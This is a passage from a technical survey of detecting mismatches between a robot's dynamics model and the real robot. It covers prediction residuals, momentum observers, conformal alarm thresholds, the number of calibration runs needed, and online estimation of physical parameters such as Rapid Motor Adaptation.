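Suppose a model predicts that a knee will be at 0.080 radians after the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but the encoder reads 0.060. Random noise would produce an error of four standard deviations only about once in 16,000 readings, so a single step is enough to notice the discrepancy.

Now suppose the encoder reads 0.075. One spread off is ordinary, and about a third of nominal readings lie at least that far away. But if twenty readings in a row are each one spread too low, the pattern is no longer ordinary. For $n$ independent errors, the pooled score is

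$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$$

which here gives $-20/\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 spreads below the prediction. The monitor has had to wait 0.4 seconds for it.

The result depends on independence, and a robot's prediction errors are seldom independent. If the model slightly misjudges how a leg swings, it will make nearly the same mistake throughout the swing, even on a healthy robot. The correct denominator then includes the correlation $\rho_k$ between errors $k$ steps apart:

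$$Z = \frac{\sum_t z_t}{\sqrt{\,n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,\rho_k\,}}$$

If the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.8 and decays geometrically ($\rho_k = 0.8^k$), the pooled score is 1.7, not the 4.5 it would be if the readings were independent. The twenty readings carry about as much evidence as three independent ones. A monitor that ignores this correlation will treat an ordinary swing as overwhelming evidence of a fault on every stride. The remedy is to measure how the pooled score varies on nominal runs instead of assuming that it scales with the square root of the number of readings.

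The sign of the errors also matters. Many scores square the errors before averaging them, which would miss this example because the average squared error is exactly 1, the value that nominal noise produces. Averaging signed errors can also hide a fault. Friction opposes motion, so a binding gearbox leaves the knee short of its predicted position as it swings forward and again as it swings back, producing errors of opposite sign that largely cancel over a full stride. Pooling signed errors within one phase of the gait avoids this.

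Even simple averaging helps in practice. Mittag and colleagues averaged their score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone, which raised the AUROC for moderate anomalies from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Their score ignores the sign of the error, so a signed version might be better at detecting a steady bias.

### Errors in units of commands

An inverse-dynamics model $\hat g$ works backwards. It takes the state before and after a step and infers which command would have produced that motion on the nominal robot. The residual is

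$$r_t = a_t - \hat g(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the stiff gearbox example, the controller commanded 2 newton-metres of torque for a target 0.1 radians ahead of the joint, but friction left only 1.5. A healthy joint would have moved the same way with a target 0.075 radians ahead, so the residual is 0.025 radians in the target position, or 0.5 newton-metres of torque.

Expressing prediction errors in the units of the command, such as torque, makes them comparable across joints. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) points out that torque errors reach the joint positions multiplied by the inverse of the mass matrix, so the same torque error moves a light link more than a heavy one. If a wrist with an inertia of 0.01 kilogram square metres receives half a newton-metre too little torque, it is 0.01 radians off after 20 milliseconds. At a hip with fifty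 times the inertia, the same fault causes an error of 0.0002 radians, which many encoders would barely register. A forward-model monitor could easily catch the fault at the wrist but miss it at the hip.

The inverse model needs the same log as a forward model, and a learned one takes about as much compute to run. But it cannot recover information that the encoder failed to record. At the hip, it has to infer half a newton-metre of torque from 0.0002 radians of motion, and sensor noise will swamp the estimate unless the monitor averages it. The inverse also sometimes has no unique answer. For example, a joint pressed against its mechanical stop stays still under any torque toward the stop.

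Engineers can write the inverse model from physics instead of learning it. For an arm with joint angles $q$ and motor torques $\tau_m$, the unexplained torque is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}} = \hat M(q)\,\ddot q + \hat C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + \hat g(q) - \tau_m$$

where $\hat M$ is the inertia matrix, $\hat C\dot q$ the torque due to centrifugal and similar effects, and $\hat g(q)$ here the torque due to gravity. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, call this the most direct method and reject it for practical use, because $\ddot q$ requires differentiating the measured angle twice. If the encoder reports every millisecond with random errors of 0.0001 radians, the computed acceleration is wrong by about 245 radians per second squared.

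One way around the problem is to use the planned motion instead of the measured motion. This works for an industrial arm that stiffly follows a smooth path. It is unsuitable for most learned walking policies, which set joint targets to produce torque rather than to give the joints a path to follow.

### The momentum observer

De Luca and Mattone (2003), in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, showed how to estimate the unexplained torque without using acceleration. For a single joint, momentum is inertia times speed, and torque changes momentum. The observer keeps a running total of the momentum the joint should have, given the torques in the model, and compares it with the momentum computed from the measured speed. If the two diverge, some torque is acting on the joint that the model doesn't include.

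For a whole arm with momentum $p = M(q)\dot q$, the residual is

$$r(t) = K\Big[\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \big(\tau_m + C^{\top}\dot q - g(q) + r\big)\,ds\,\Big]$$

and if the model is exact, differentiating gives

$$\dot r = K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

The residual follows the unexplained torque with a lag of $1/K$. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, use $K = 50$ per second and an update every millisecond. With those values, if our gearbox suddenly starts losing half a newton-metre of torque, the residual reaches 0.32 newton-metres after 20 milliseconds and 0.48 after 60. A larger $K$ responds faster but lets through more noise. The observer should run in the fast motor-control loop, because it would not smooth anything if it were updated only every 20 milliseconds with the same gain.

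Each component of $r$ responds only to the torque at its own joint, so a fault in the third motor appears in the third component. But the observer does not distinguish between friction, a collision, a payload and a motor that delivers less torque than it should, because all of them enter as torque that the model does not account for. It may also be impossible to tell where on a link a contact occurred. On a two-joint leg, a contact in the plane has three unknowns (two components of force and a position), while the joints supply only two torques, according to *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025).

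The method needs joint angles, joint speeds, and motor torques (from torque sensors or motor current). It also needs the mass, centre of mass and inertia of every link. The standard recursive algorithm for computing the terms takes time proportional to the number of joints, and Haddadin and colleagues report that all three of their implementations run in real time. Commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB use the approach.

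Walking robots are harder because no motor drives the trunk directly, so the calculation has to include the trunk's motion in the momentum, along with the large forces from the ground on the feet. *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots* (2024) sets up the observer for this case. *Proprioceptive External Torque Learning for Floating Base Robot* (2023) notes that in a humanoid with high gear ratios and no joint torque sensors, friction can dominate the joint torque, so the residual is only as good as the friction estimate. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) splits the estimated force into a part due to collisions and a part due to all other disturbances. It aims to remove the second part, which contains much of what someone looking for a dynamics gap would want to examine.

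### Which robot the model describes

The reference model determines which differences a residual measures, just as the calibration data determine which differences Munn and colleagues' alarm reports. *Real-to-Sim* (Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three comparisons: the simulator with a simple dynamic model, the real robot with that model, and the real robot with the simulator. Only the last measures the simulation-to-reality gap.

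In the knee example, a model fitted to simulation predicts 0.080 radians, but the healthy real knee averages 0.076 because the real motor is a little weaker. The residual of $-0.004$ is the transfer gap. A model fitted to the real robot predicts 0.076, so its residual is zero. Months later, the gearbox has worn and the knee reaches only 0.071. The simulation-fitted model's residual is now $-0.009$, which combines the transfer gap with the new fault. The robot-fitted model's residual is $-0.005$, which comes only from the new fault.

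Pooling readings makes the choice more important. The transfer gap of 0.8 spreads is harmless in a single reading, but it grows to 3.6 spreads when twenty independent readings are pooled. A monitor with a simulation-fitted model and a tight threshold would therefore keep raising false alarms on a healthy robot.

A model fitted to data from the real robot avoids this, but such data are scarce, and the model is unreliable in states the robot has not yet visited. It also treats any fault present during the recording as normal. If the engineers refit it every week, each new version accounts for the wear so far, and the prediction error does not reveal it.

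Beddow and colleagues train the model in simulation across a wide range of motor strengths and payloads. They then collect a few nominal runs on the real crane (ten in their tests) and measure how far each new residual lies from the residuals of those runs. This subtracts the constant part of the transfer gap without training a model on scarce data. It cannot subtract the part that changes with speed or posture. That part widens the range of residuals that count as normal and so hides small faults. The researchers acknowledge that a harmless change of conditions, such as a mobile robot moving onto different terrain, may also raise a false alarm.

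A forward model that receives an estimate of the current physical conditions can adapt to a weakened motor and keep predicting accurately, so the residual shrinks even though the fault remains. When Beddow and colleagues held that estimate at its nominal value, prediction error detected faults with an average precision of 0.90. When they let the estimate track the crane's current conditions, the model predicted the faulty crane better, but average precision fell to 0.81. The same could happen with any model that takes in a long history of recent motion. A builder can test for it by injecting a lasting fault and checking whether the residual fades.

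The momentum observer relies on a rigid-body model, which may match neither the simulator nor the robot. If the simulator includes gearbox friction and the observer's model does not, that friction will appear as unexplained torque even in simulation. Running the same observer in simulation and on the robot makes the results comparable. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) runs a momentum observer on a robot hand in both simulation and hardware, but uses it to detect when each finger has touched the object.

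### Whether elaborate scores do better

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tests combining these ingredients on PushT, a benchmark in which a round pusher moves a block across a plane. Each example is a recorded window of 32 steps (3.2 seconds) containing the pusher's positions and the goal positions that commanded it. Editing either the positions or the goals, but never both, turned 700 nominal windows into 5,250 perturbed ones. The edits included adding a brief bump to the path, delaying it, rotating part of it, and reversing or shifting a few goals.

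Five small networks predicted each next position. The plain score was the largest one-step error in the window, measured from the average prediction $\mu$ of the five:

$$d = \max_{i}\sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(s_{i+1,j}-\mu_{i,j}\big)^2}$$

A second score was each error divided by the sum of the networks' disagreement and a small constant. A third was the largest of this scaled error, a measure of abrupt position changes and a measure of abrupt command changes. The AUROC was 0.982 for the plain error, 0.972 for the scaled error and 0.957 for the third score.

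The combination did worse because one high component is enough to make a maximum high, so a nominal window in which the operator changes direction sharply can score higher than a perturbed one. The scaled error probably did worse because it was divided by the networks' disagreement, which tended to be larger in perturbed windows and separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.828 on its own. Dividing by disagreement lowered scores that should have been high. This need not contradict the crane results, where dividing by a spread helped, because the crane model's spread was a learned estimate of each prediction's uncertainty, while the PushT networks' disagreement reflected how unfamiliar the input was.

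The study is weak evidence about real robots. Editing one record but not its partner creates the inconsistency that a forward model measures, so the test favors plain prediction error. No physical parameter changed, the windows overlap, and the scores come from a single training run without error bars. The 0.01 difference between the first two scores might not appear in a second run. The practical advice still seems sound: every measure should be logged for later diagnosis, but a measure should trigger the alarm only if it improves detection on the intended task.

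Mittag and colleagues' larger comparison, with ten policies in each environment, supports the same conclusion. They calculate AUROC by comparing each score after an anomaly starts with the score at the same step of an otherwise identical run without the anomaly.

| Score | AUROC | Delay (steps) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forward error | 0.911 | 11.8 | 0.6 µs |
| Ensemble with sampled predictions | 0.917 | 12.5 | 222 µs |
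| Forward and reverse likelihood, calibrated and averaged | 0.958 | 11.1 | 1.7 µs |

The ensemble needs about 350 times as much computation as plain error and performs almost no better. The last method, which the researchers proposed themselves, adds a second network that predicts the previous state from the next one. When they removed only this network, the AUROC did not change significantly and alarms came about two steps sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. The improvement over plain error seems to have come from averaging over 20 steps and from comparing each score with its normal value at that point in the run. The comparison alone cut the delay by 16 steps for medium-strength anomalies. Both changes matter most for faint anomalies. At the weakest level, the last method scored 0.923 and plain error scored 0.809.

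These figures are also limited evidence about the dynamics gap, because three of the four anomalies used to produce them are edits to recorded sensor readings. Only one, a stuck actuator, changes how the simulated robot moves.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, present an even simpler detector that uses only the average of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that it matches or beats more complex detectors with about 600 times less computation. But the average over an episode is available only after the episode ends, so this result is more relevant to reviewing logs than to warning a robot that is about to fall.

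### What a residual can miss or misreport

As with a replay, a residual can stay small because the motion doesn't depend on the changed parameter. For example, a one-kilogram tool at the end of a half-metre forearm adds 4.9 newton-metres of torque at the elbow when the forearm is held level, but none when it hangs straight down at rest. Haddadin and colleagues describe the general case for contact, in which a force doesn't change the joint torques if it points in a direction in which the joints cannot move the contact point, such as a push along a fully stretched arm. A working robot moves as its task requires, usually with no chance to choose more revealing motions, so a small residual is evidence only about the movements the robot has actually made.

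Feedback control can also hide a fault by correcting its effect on the robot's motion. De Luca's slides describe a two-link laboratory arm whose controller holds the first joint at 30 degrees. When the first motor loses 10 percent of its power for a fraction of a second, the plotted joint angles show no visible sign of it. The loss does show up in the filtered momentum residual, because the observer compares the motion with the commanded torque. Learned models can also benefit from receiving the command. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, models given the command had only a small advantage over models given just the states. Their AUROC was 0.01 higher and their detection delay about six steps shorter, perhaps because the policies were nearly deterministic and the state already implied the command.

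Recording commands does not help if the correction happens at a lower level of control than the one recorded. Many motor drives have their own speed controllers, which raise the current when the motor lags. The strain on the motor then shows up only in the current, while a log of speed commands looks normal.

Large residuals can also be misleading. Friction varies with load, temperature and time, so an observer calibrated on a cold robot may report a fault once the gearbox has warmed up. Learned models have a similar weakness because their error usually changes during a run. Mittag and colleagues gave their detectors healthy runs and marked the later part of each as if a fault had begun there. Eight of the fifteen detectors distinguished the two parts. An evaluation that compares scores before and after a fault within one run will wrongly credit such a detector for changes that occur even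 without a fault.

Better sensing reduces this problem. *Failure detection and isolation in robotic manipulators using joint torque sensors* (2009) argues that measuring torque at the joint removes friction, backlash and flexibility from the model, along with the errors they bring. For collision detection, Haddadin and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to filter out slow changes in the residual, since model errors tend to vary slowly and impacts do not. This filter would be a mistake for detecting the dynamics gap because it would remove the slow changes caused by payloads, wear and warming motors.

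Finally, a large residual can accurately reflect a mismatch that does no harm. If a walking robot's arm brushes a curtain, the contact produces an unexplained torque at the shoulder, but the robot stays on course. On the robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping*, an unexplained torque on a stalled finger means that the grasp is proceeding as planned. To distinguish such cases from harmful ones, a monitor needs data from nominal runs that include the movements and contacts of normal work.

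## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor compares its score with a threshold at every control step, so even a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up over a run. At 50 decisions per second, a ten-minute run contains 30,000 decisions. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a healthy run produces three false alarms on average. If the decisions are independent, 95 percent of healthy runs produce at least one.

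To keep the false positive rate for a run of $N$ independent decisions at $\alpha$, the chance $p$ per decision has to satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^N = \alpha$$

For 30,000 decisions and a limit of 0.5 percent, $p$ is about 1.7 in ten million. If the noise followed a bell curve, the threshold would only have to rise from 3.7 to 5.1 standard deviations. But real prediction errors tend to include more extreme values than a bell curve does, for instance when a foot lands hard. An event this rare occurs about once in 33 hours of operation, so a few minutes of data are not enough to set the threshold.

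The allowed probability of a false alarm at each step can be higher when scores are correlated across steps. Suppose each hard landing keeps the score above the threshold for ten steps. An average of three false-alarm steps per run then makes up an average of 0.3 separate alarms, so 26 percent of healthy runs contain a false alarm, compared with 95 percent if steps were independent. The allowed probability per step is therefore ten times higher. The stricter limit is safe under any correlation, because the probability of at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step.

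Correlation also weakens the common precaution of waiting for several high readings in a row. *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contact detector for robot arms that requires three. Under that rule, if readings were independent, each could have a 0.55 percent chance of crossing the threshold and the ten-minute run would still meet its 0.5 percent limit. But if spikes last ten steps, waiting for three high readings hardly helps. The safest approach is to calibrate on the highest score from each whole run, because that score already reflects any correlation.

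### From the largest nominal value to a conformal threshold

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the largest score in the nominal data plus a margin. Munn and colleagues use a margin of five standard deviations for single channels and three for the average over channels. A single glitch can determine the largest score, and the probability that a nominal score will exceed the threshold is unknown unless one assumes a distribution for the extreme scores. Other rules base the threshold on the typical spread. For a soft robot arm, *A Model-Based Decoupling Strategy for Proprioception and Contact Sensing* (2026) uses 1.5 times the median absolute deviation of the residuals in 60 seconds of touch-free motion, a multiplier chosen by trial.

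Without a margin, the largest value does come with a probability. Suppose an engineer records 19 nominal runs, and a twentieth follows under the same conditions. Each of the twenty is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run exceeds all the others with a probability of 1 in 20. This holds for any distribution of scores. Conformal prediction extends the argument to other rates. Sort the highest scores of $n$ calibration runs from smallest to largest, and set the threshold at position

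$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A new nominal run then exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. This argument assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Calibrating on one-minute runs and then operating for ten minutes violates this assumption because a longer run has more opportunities for a high score.

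Limiting the false positive rate to 0.5 percent takes at least 199 calibration runs, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the sorted list of calibration scores. Munn and colleagues calibrated their hardware monitor on three one-minute runs, from which no conformal threshold could guarantee a rate below 25 percent. They decided against conformal thresholds because they had many channels, nominal spikes were rare and they wanted a very low false positive rate. Instead, they relied on a margin to make up for the missing data.

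The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets one might have collected. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from a guarantee that holds, with high confidence, for the set actually collected. With 19 runs, there is a 38 percent chance ($0.95^{19}$) that all fall below the true 95 percent point. If they do, the threshold is too low, and the monitor will raise false alarms in more than 5 percent of runs for as long as it is in use. Reducing that risk to 5 percent takes 59 runs.

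A constant threshold suits a score that changes little during a task. For scores that rise and fall as the task proceeds, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Foresight* (2026) use a band that varies with time:

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t, \qquad R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and spread of nominal scores at time $t$, $R_i$ is the largest scaled departure in calibration run $i$, and $\hat q$ is the conformal threshold for the values $R_i$. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, estimate the average from one group of runs and the width of the band from another, as the exact guarantee requires. On their real two-armed robot, they used between 12 and 23 runs to set the width. A 5 percent guarantee needs at least 19, so bands set from fewer runs could not have had one.

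Some monitors instead take a quantile of the scores at each time step separately, which does not limit false alarms over a whole run. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared the rules on five manipulation tasks, two of them on real robots:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
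|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Quantile at each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The first two rules were supposed to limit false alarms to between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the setting, or 5.5 percent on average. They produced more false alarms than that, probably because some of the successful runs involved altered objects, which the guarantee does not cover. The same runs were also used to both train and calibrate the detector.

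### What transfer does to the guarantee

Calibration runs from a simulator are not exchangeable with a new run from a real robot, so the guarantee can fail badly, as studies of spacecraft cameras show. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) describes a system that was calibrated on synthetic images and outputs a set of possible positions and orientations. On up to 43.5 percent of real images, the set looked plausible but excluded the true one. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports that, for one model, regions meant to contain the true orientation 90 percent of the time did so on only 9 to 27 percent of real images. Adapting the network to real images made it more accurate, but the regions still contained the true orientation only 11 to 29 percent of the time,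 because the threshold had not changed.

In a mismatch monitor, the same failure would appear as constant false alarms on healthy robots. Reweighting the simulated runs to resemble real ones could correct this, but *Unreasonable Confidence* points out that it requires the two distributions to overlap, and after transfer they barely do. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes another approach, which assumes a limit on how far the distributions differ. If no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between simulation and reality, a threshold set for a 2 percent false alarm rate in simulation guarantees a rate of at most 5 percent in reality. But estimating that limit takes real runs.

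Chenni and colleagues reduced silent failures to at most 3.3 percent by calibrating on synthetic images altered to look real. They had to start from synthetic images because nobody knows the true pose in a photograph taken in orbit. A mismatch monitor is easier to calibrate on real data because it needs only runs verified as healthy.

### Simulated or real calibration runs

In the earlier knee example, the weaker real motor leaves the knee 4 milliradians short of its predicted angle, and a gearbox fault adds another 5. Suppose the shortfall, averaged over one phase of the stride, also varies by 2 milliradians either way. In each case, the engineer sets the threshold 1 milliradian above the largest calibration value.

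| Robot being monitored | Shortfall (milliradians) | Threshold 3, from simulation | Threshold 7, from a healthy real robot | Threshold 12, from a real robot with a binding gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −2 to 2 | silent | silent | silent |
| Healthy real | 2 to 6 | alarm | silent | silent |
| Real, gearbox binding | 7 to 11 | alarm | alarm | silent |

The threshold from simulation reveals the transfer gap but, unlike the threshold from the healthy robot, cannot separate a healthy real robot from a faulty one. In the last column, the fault was already present during calibration, so the monitor treats it as normal. If the monitor also had a lower limit, it would raise an alarm after the repair. A builder can reduce this risk by first checking the calibration run against the simulated threshold and finding out why the run exceeds it before accepting the run as nominal.

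A real calibration run also covers only the movements made in it. Zhu and colleagues had an arm push stacks of books and set each detector's threshold at the lowest value that gave no alarm in nine contact-free repetitions of the push. A comparison detector, a neural torque predictor, detected every push against the heaviest stack. When they added one recording of more varied contact-free motion to the calibration data, the predictor's threshold rose about two and a half times and it detected nothing. The threshold of their own detector, which gives less weight to joints whose torque is hard to predict, changed by less than 7.4 percent, and it still detected 74 percent of contacts.

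One detector raised no alarms during calibration but spent 3.3 percent of the time in false alarm on new, varied motion. Allowing false alarms for 1 percent of the calibration time raised detection to 96 percent, but it also raised false alarms on the new motion to 12.4 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when the task changed. Thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions flagged most successful runs that began with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new color. The researchers suggest that some of these alarms were justified, because the robot often moved slowly and jerkily even when it succeeded.

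### Limits for single channels and for contact

Averaging across channels can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a monitor tracks 48 independent channels, and one rises by six standard deviations. The average rises by 0.125 standard deviations, less than its normal spread of 0.144. If all 48 channels rise by one standard deviation, no single channel looks unusual, but the average rises by almost seven times its normal spread. A monitor therefore benefits from a limit on each channel and another on the average.

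Setting a separate limit for each channel creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Over ten minutes, 48 channels give 1.44 million comparisons, and with normally distributed noise the threshold would have to rise from 5.1 to 5.8 standard deviations to keep the same false-alarm rate. That small increase is worth accepting to catch local faults, and Munn and colleagues found that scoring by the worst channel detected more than scoring by the average. An engineer can also scale the channels, take the largest value in each run and calibrate a single threshold on those values.

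Contact makes prediction harder, so some monitors raise the threshold while it lasts. Zhou and Miao (2026), in *EWAM*, use

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 + a\,v_t + b\,c_t + d\,h_t$$

where $v_t$ is the variance of recent prediction errors, $c_t$ is 1 during abnormal contact, and $h_t$ is 1 when the robot misperceives an object or closes its gripper on nothing. In their simulated manipulation system, collisions and empty grasps trigger a correction whatever the threshold, so the looser limit does not hide them. Without such a backup the rule is risky, because a loose gearbox makes the errors more variable and so raises the threshold meant to catch it. On a walking robot it would be safer to set fixed limits for each gait phase from nominal runs, and to take the phase from the planned gait instead of the measured contact.

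### Learning when to stop

These rules all limit false alarms but guarantee nothing about the faults a monitor misses. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang) proves a guarantee under changed dynamics for a policy that imitates an expert. The guarantee requires recordings of the expert's states and commands under training conditions, and of only the same expert's states under the new conditions. The basic version assumes that policies are deterministic and that the expert's policy belongs to a known finite class $\Pi$.

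The method keeps every policy in the class that reproduces all the recorded commands. One of these runs the robot, and a small group of the others serves as validators. The robot stops at any state where a validator would issue a different command. The algorithm uses recordings from the new conditions to look for a group of validators that seldom stops the robot later than when any other remaining policy, possibly the expert's own, would first choose a different command. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the run.

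Policies that choose commands at random nearly always differ a little, so the rule for them adds up the differences over the run and stops when the total exceeds a budget $\theta$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big(1-\sum_a \sqrt{\pi_k(a)\,\pi_{0,k}(a)}\Big) > \theta$$

The inner sum compares the command probabilities of a validator $\pi$ and the running policy $\pi_0$ at step $k$. It equals 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

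The theorem limits how often the rule stops a run under training conditions. It also limits the loss under the new conditions, meaning the extra cost relative to the expert up to the moment of stopping. In the deterministic case with $n$ recordings of each kind, the stopping rate and the loss, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run, are both at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k=\lceil \log_2(5/\delta)\rceil$$

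with probability $1-\delta$, provided $n$ is at least $6k\ln|\Pi|$. For a million candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, bringing this bound down to 5 percent would take about 8.4 million recordings of each kind. The experiments used 30 recordings with commands and an approximate version of the algorithm, so their results have to stand on their own.

In those experiments, the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. With a simulated pendulum 40 percent heavier than in training, the rule closed 99.8 percent of the performance gap between the policy and the expert, and it stopped 2.4 percent of runs under training conditions. With a two-legged walker whose motors had 40 percent of their normal torque, it closed 51 percent of the gap. At 60 percent torque, or in wind, it closed 11 to 14 percent, and after a single shove it closed none. Like ensembles, the rule misses a mismatch that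 leaves the robot in familiar states.

The theorem sets no general limit on how often the rule stops runs under the new conditions, and the rule may stop nearly all of them. The loss it limits excludes anything that happens after the stop, which matters for a humanoid stopped in mid-stride. The theorem also requires recordings of an expert under the new conditions. These may not exist before deployment, and they certainly won't for a fault that develops during deployment, such as a gearbox that starts to bind.

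### How many nominal runs a claim needs

On hardware, Munn and colleagues' monitor raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 nominal runs, or 6.7 percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval shows how uncertain that figure is. Its upper end is the false positive rate at which one alarm or none in 15 runs would have a probability of only 2.5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{15} + 15\,p\,(1-p)^{14} = 0.025$$

The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate is $p = 0.32$. The lower end is the rate at which one or more alarms in 15 runs would have a probability of 2.5 percent. Solving $1-(1-p)^{15} = 0.025$ gives $p = 0.0017$, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 32 percent. Even with no false alarms, 15 runs would only have shown with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 18 percent.

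If every test run is clean, the number needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$ is the smallest $n$ for which $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$, or roughly $3/\alpha$:

| Claimed false positive rate | Clean runs needed | Time at ten minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| below 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| below 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |

A single false alarm raises the last requirement to about 950 runs. That many runs are easy to get in simulation, where Munn and colleagues ran 4,096 robots at a time, half of them nominal. Ten alarms in 2,048 nominal runs would give an interval of 0.2 to 0.9 percent for the false-alarm rate, but the interval would apply only to simulated robots.

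These calculations assume that the runs are independent and were not used to choose the threshold. Sixty one-minute pieces of a single hour's log are not sixty independent runs, because they share a floor, a battery and a motor temperature. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, 0.5 percent per run means about one every 33 hours when runs last ten minutes, but about one every 3.3 hours when they last one minute.

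## Estimating physical parameters during operation

A payload and a stiff gearbox can produce residuals of the same size. Online system identification methods estimate the robot's physical conditions from its recent motion to try to tell such causes apart. Most researchers built these estimators to help a policy adapt, so the evidence about using them as detectors comes from experiments on adaptation.

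Bao and colleagues distinguish two forms, both of which start from a short history $h_t$ of observations and commands:

$$\text{explicit:}\quad \hat\phi_t = E(h_t), \qquad\qquad \text{implicit:}\quad z_t = g(h_t)$$

Explicit estimators output named physical quantities, such as a mass of 3 kilograms or a friction coefficient of 0.4. Implicit estimators output a latent context, a short learned vector that summarizes the current conditions without naming them. In both cases the policy receives the result as an extra input. Engineers have long computed explicit estimates with Kalman filters and recursive least squares, which adjust the estimate after every reading. Newer estimators are neural networks trained in a simulator, where the true values are known.

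### A policy that takes the physics as an input

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained a "universal policy" across many simulated worlds and gave it the true physical parameters of each one. They then trained a second network to estimate those parameters from three time steps of motion. The combination worked badly at first because the estimator had been trained only on runs in which the policy received correct parameters. Its first mistake therefore led to motions unlike any in its training data. They solved this by adding runs in which the policy acted on the estimator's output, and later methods do the same.

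Yu and colleagues tested a simulated one-legged hopper on a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres. In the run they plot, the coefficient there was 0.55, and the friction estimate followed the change, although friction had never changed within a training run. The hopper did worse when the researchers held the policy's friction input at 0.9.

Another result from Yu and colleagues shows why such an estimate should not be treated as a measurement. When a simulated cart had to swing up a pole that was longer and heavier than any in training, the policy did much better with the estimated parameters than with the true ones. The researchers suggest that the estimator had learned to vary its output over time, which switched the policy between behaviors it already had. If so, the estimates that worked best for control did not describe the pole accurately.

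### Rapid Motor Adaptation step by step

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a latent context on a real quadruped, the 12-kilogram Unitree A1. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), has two training stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 numbers $e_t$: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of each motor, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses them to 8, and the policy uses these together with the robot's state $x_t$ and its own previous command:

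$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together. The encoder therefore keeps whatever helps the policy earn reward and may discard the rest.

A real robot has no direct access to the 17 simulator parameters. In the second training stage, another network, the adaptation module, therefore learns to estimate their 8-number encoding, $z_t$, from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. Training minimizes $\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$, where $\hat z_t$ is the module's estimate, on runs in which the simulated robot acts on these estimates.

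On the real A1, the policy runs 100 times per second and the module updates its estimate about 10 times per second. Just after a sudden change in conditions, the half-second window includes motion from both before and after the change. The estimate can start to shift at the next update, but it may take about 0.6 seconds to depend only on motion from after the change.

### The oil-patch trial

To test the method on a slippery surface, Kumar and colleagues poured oil on a plastic sheet and covered the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed successfully in 90 percent of runs. For one run, they plot the first and fifth of the eight components. Both shift when the feet begin to slip, about two seconds in. The gait then returns to roughly its original rhythm, with slightly higher torque at the knee, while the two components stay at their new values. They also plot the second and seventh components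 for a run in which someone throws a 5-kilogram payload onto the robot's back. Both components jump and stay shifted.

The latent context is interesting for detection because it still differs from its earlier value after the gait has recovered, when an observer might think the floor was normal again.

This is weak evidence for a detector, though. Each plot shows two components of the code from a single run, and the pair differs between plots. Kumar and colleagues set no alarm threshold and measured no false alarm rate. The 90 percent is the share of runs in which the robot got across, not the share of slips that an alarm would have caught. Terrain height is also one of the 17 encoded numbers, so the code may well shift when a healthy robot steps on a stone. To build an alarm, an engineer would have to record the code on all the surfaces the robot normally walks on and set a threshold for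 how far the code can move from those values.

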